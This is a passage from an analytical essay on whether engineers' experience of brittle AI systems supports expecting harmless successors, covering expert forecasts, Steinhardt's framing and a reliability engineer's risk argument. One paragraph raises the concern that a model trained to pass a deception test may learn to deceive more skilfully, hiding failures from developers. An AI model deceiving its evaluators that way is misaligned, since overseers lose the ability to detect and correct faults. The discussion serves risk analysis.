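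The answer only partly supports premise 2, that more capable successors will stay brittle. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that the report's panel of 24 researchers identified. Current systems are poor at long-term planning, can't keep learning after training, lack a human-like memory for events and reason badly about causes. Most of these are missing capabilities, which new methods could provide even if scaling never does. A catastrophe also might not require AGI, as the false alarm of 1983 suggests. The respondents were not complacent about risk, since 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

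### What engineers see at work

Practitioners' testimony is strongest on premise 1, that deployed systems are brittle. Benchmarks have fixed questions and known answers, but engineers also see what happens when a supplier changes a data format, users make unexpected requests, or the right answer arrives two weeks late. No test score would have revealed the flipped training labels that Shankar and colleagues heard about. Such reports are also more credible because companies gain nothing when their engineers admit that a product fails. That reason for believing engineers doesn't apply when they give assurances that the product's successors will be harmless.

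Engineers see an unrepresentative sample of a system's behavior, because people call them when something breaks. Suppose a product handles 10,000 requests a month and fails on 5% of them, or 500. Its successor handles 100,000 and fails on 1%, or 1,000. The staff who deal with complaints now see twice as many failures, although the failure rate has fallen by four-fifths. Engineers who also study successful requests can correct for this. Failures that nobody notices have the opposite effect, because they go unreported and make the system look more reliable than it is.

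Such experience is therefore much better evidence that a kind of failure exists than of whether it is becoming rarer. Premise 2 depends on the trend, and measuring it requires running successive models on the same tasks and counting the successes as well as the failures.

Many practitioners also work with models that lag behind the best. If time horizons double every four months and a company switches to the newest model once a year, just before each switch the newest model available has a time horizon eight times as long as the one its engineers are using. Developers may have even better models that they haven't released. An engineer who tried agents two years ago and gave up on them may still be relying on that experience. Practitioners' observations can therefore be accurate about last year's product but misleading about what already exists elsewhere.

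### From today's systems to later ones

Even an engineer with access to the newest model would have to predict its successors, which takes a different skill from diagnosing faults. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI risks. His "Engineering" approach is to start from existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. His "Philosophy" approach is to consider very advanced systems and allow thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones.

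People who take the two approaches tend to disagree about premise 2, though both consider robustness to new conditions important. Steinhardt says that someone who takes the Philosophy approach might regard the troubles of self-driving cars as temporary, because engineers will train the cars on more data. That person would worry more about situations in which humans can't provide the data even in principle. The experiments on CLIP partly support the idea that more data will fix such troubles, since adding drawings to the training data largely repaired CLIP's weakness on them.

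Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side and came to believe that most machine learning researchers underrate the Philosophy approach. He argues that models have changed in kind as they grew, so anyone who takes past evidence seriously should expect later systems to differ from today's in ways that today's failures don't reveal. A critic of the next essay in his series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, complained that all of its evidence came from the Engineering approach. Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths. He thought that researchers by default base about 95% of a prediction on data and 5% on philosophy, and he recommended something closer to an even split.

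He also holds that the Philosophy side underrates data, and that findings about current systems generalise surprisingly far. This point helps practitioners, but it supports some of their evidence more than the rest. Researchers have found adversarial examples in one generation of models after another for more than ten years, so it is reasonable to expect more. A high rate of invented facts in one product is much weaker evidence about the next, because some recent models have cut that rate sharply by declining to answer.

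Forecasting records give some idea of how well experts make such predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score by any model on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

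The miss looks larger in percentages than it was, because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the article pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The best earlier models had solved one each and three in total. A programming score also measures capability rather than reliability, and in the Princeton study reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Experts could therefore underestimate what models will solve and still be right that the models will remain unreliable.

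The institute also ran a tournament in 2022, in which 169 people forecast the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, and overall, specialists had done no better on them than superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records who usually aren't specialists in the subject. Deep knowledge of a field evidently doesn't guarantee better forecasts about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views on extinction.

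AI specialists seem to have predicted recent AI progress somewhat better than non-specialists. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

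Some forecasters erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Practitioners who expect slow progress should probably shorten their timelines, but by less than the boldest predictions suggest.

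### A reliability engineer's opposite conclusion

Some people with long experience of unreliable machines find the state of AI alarming. One is a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer who wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, published the piece in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

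Reliability engineers estimate how likely each possible accident is and how bad it would be. The engineer writes that the highest risk managers of a well-run refinery routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Reliability engineers can make such estimates because they have years of records and detailed models of how equipment fails. AI developers have benchmarks, and they can hardly predict what a new model will be able to do before they build it. A mature industry doesn't begin an operation that could cause a catastrophe unless it can show that the operation is safe enough.

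The engineer is especially worried about hidden failures, because developers can't repair a fault they haven't noticed. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. Developers can test whether a model deceives people when it has something to gain, and they can see when it fails. But if they then train the model to pass the test, they may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would hide the failure. Practitioners know silent failures well, but some take them as a sign that AI is too clumsy to be dangerous.

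Premise 2 separates the two conclusions. The engineer accepts something close to the brittleness argument for the past, writing that systems before ChatGPT posed no meaningful threat because they could not design new pathogens or match human strategic thinking. But the engineer thinks "times are changing" and that later systems may have those abilities. An immature field will mostly produce disappointing products if successors stay as limited as practitioners expect, but if they become highly competent, the same immaturity means that nobody can be confident of controlling them.

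The article doesn't argue at length for that growth in competence. It treats extinction as a credible scenario and cites a probability of 5–10% from a 2023 survey of AI experts, though the engineer thinks the risk is much higher. Someone confident of premise 2 will reject both estimates. The engineer is also one person who chose to write for MIRI, so the article can't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

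The two sides also differ in how much risk they would accept, so two engineers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to stop. The engineer cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided during the Manhattan Project to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in 1,000,000. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a practitioner who is 99% sure of premise 2 would put the total risk at about 0.2%. That is more than 600 times Compton's limit, though many people would call it low. Complete certainty about premise 2 would still leave a risk of 0.1%, more than 300 times the limit.
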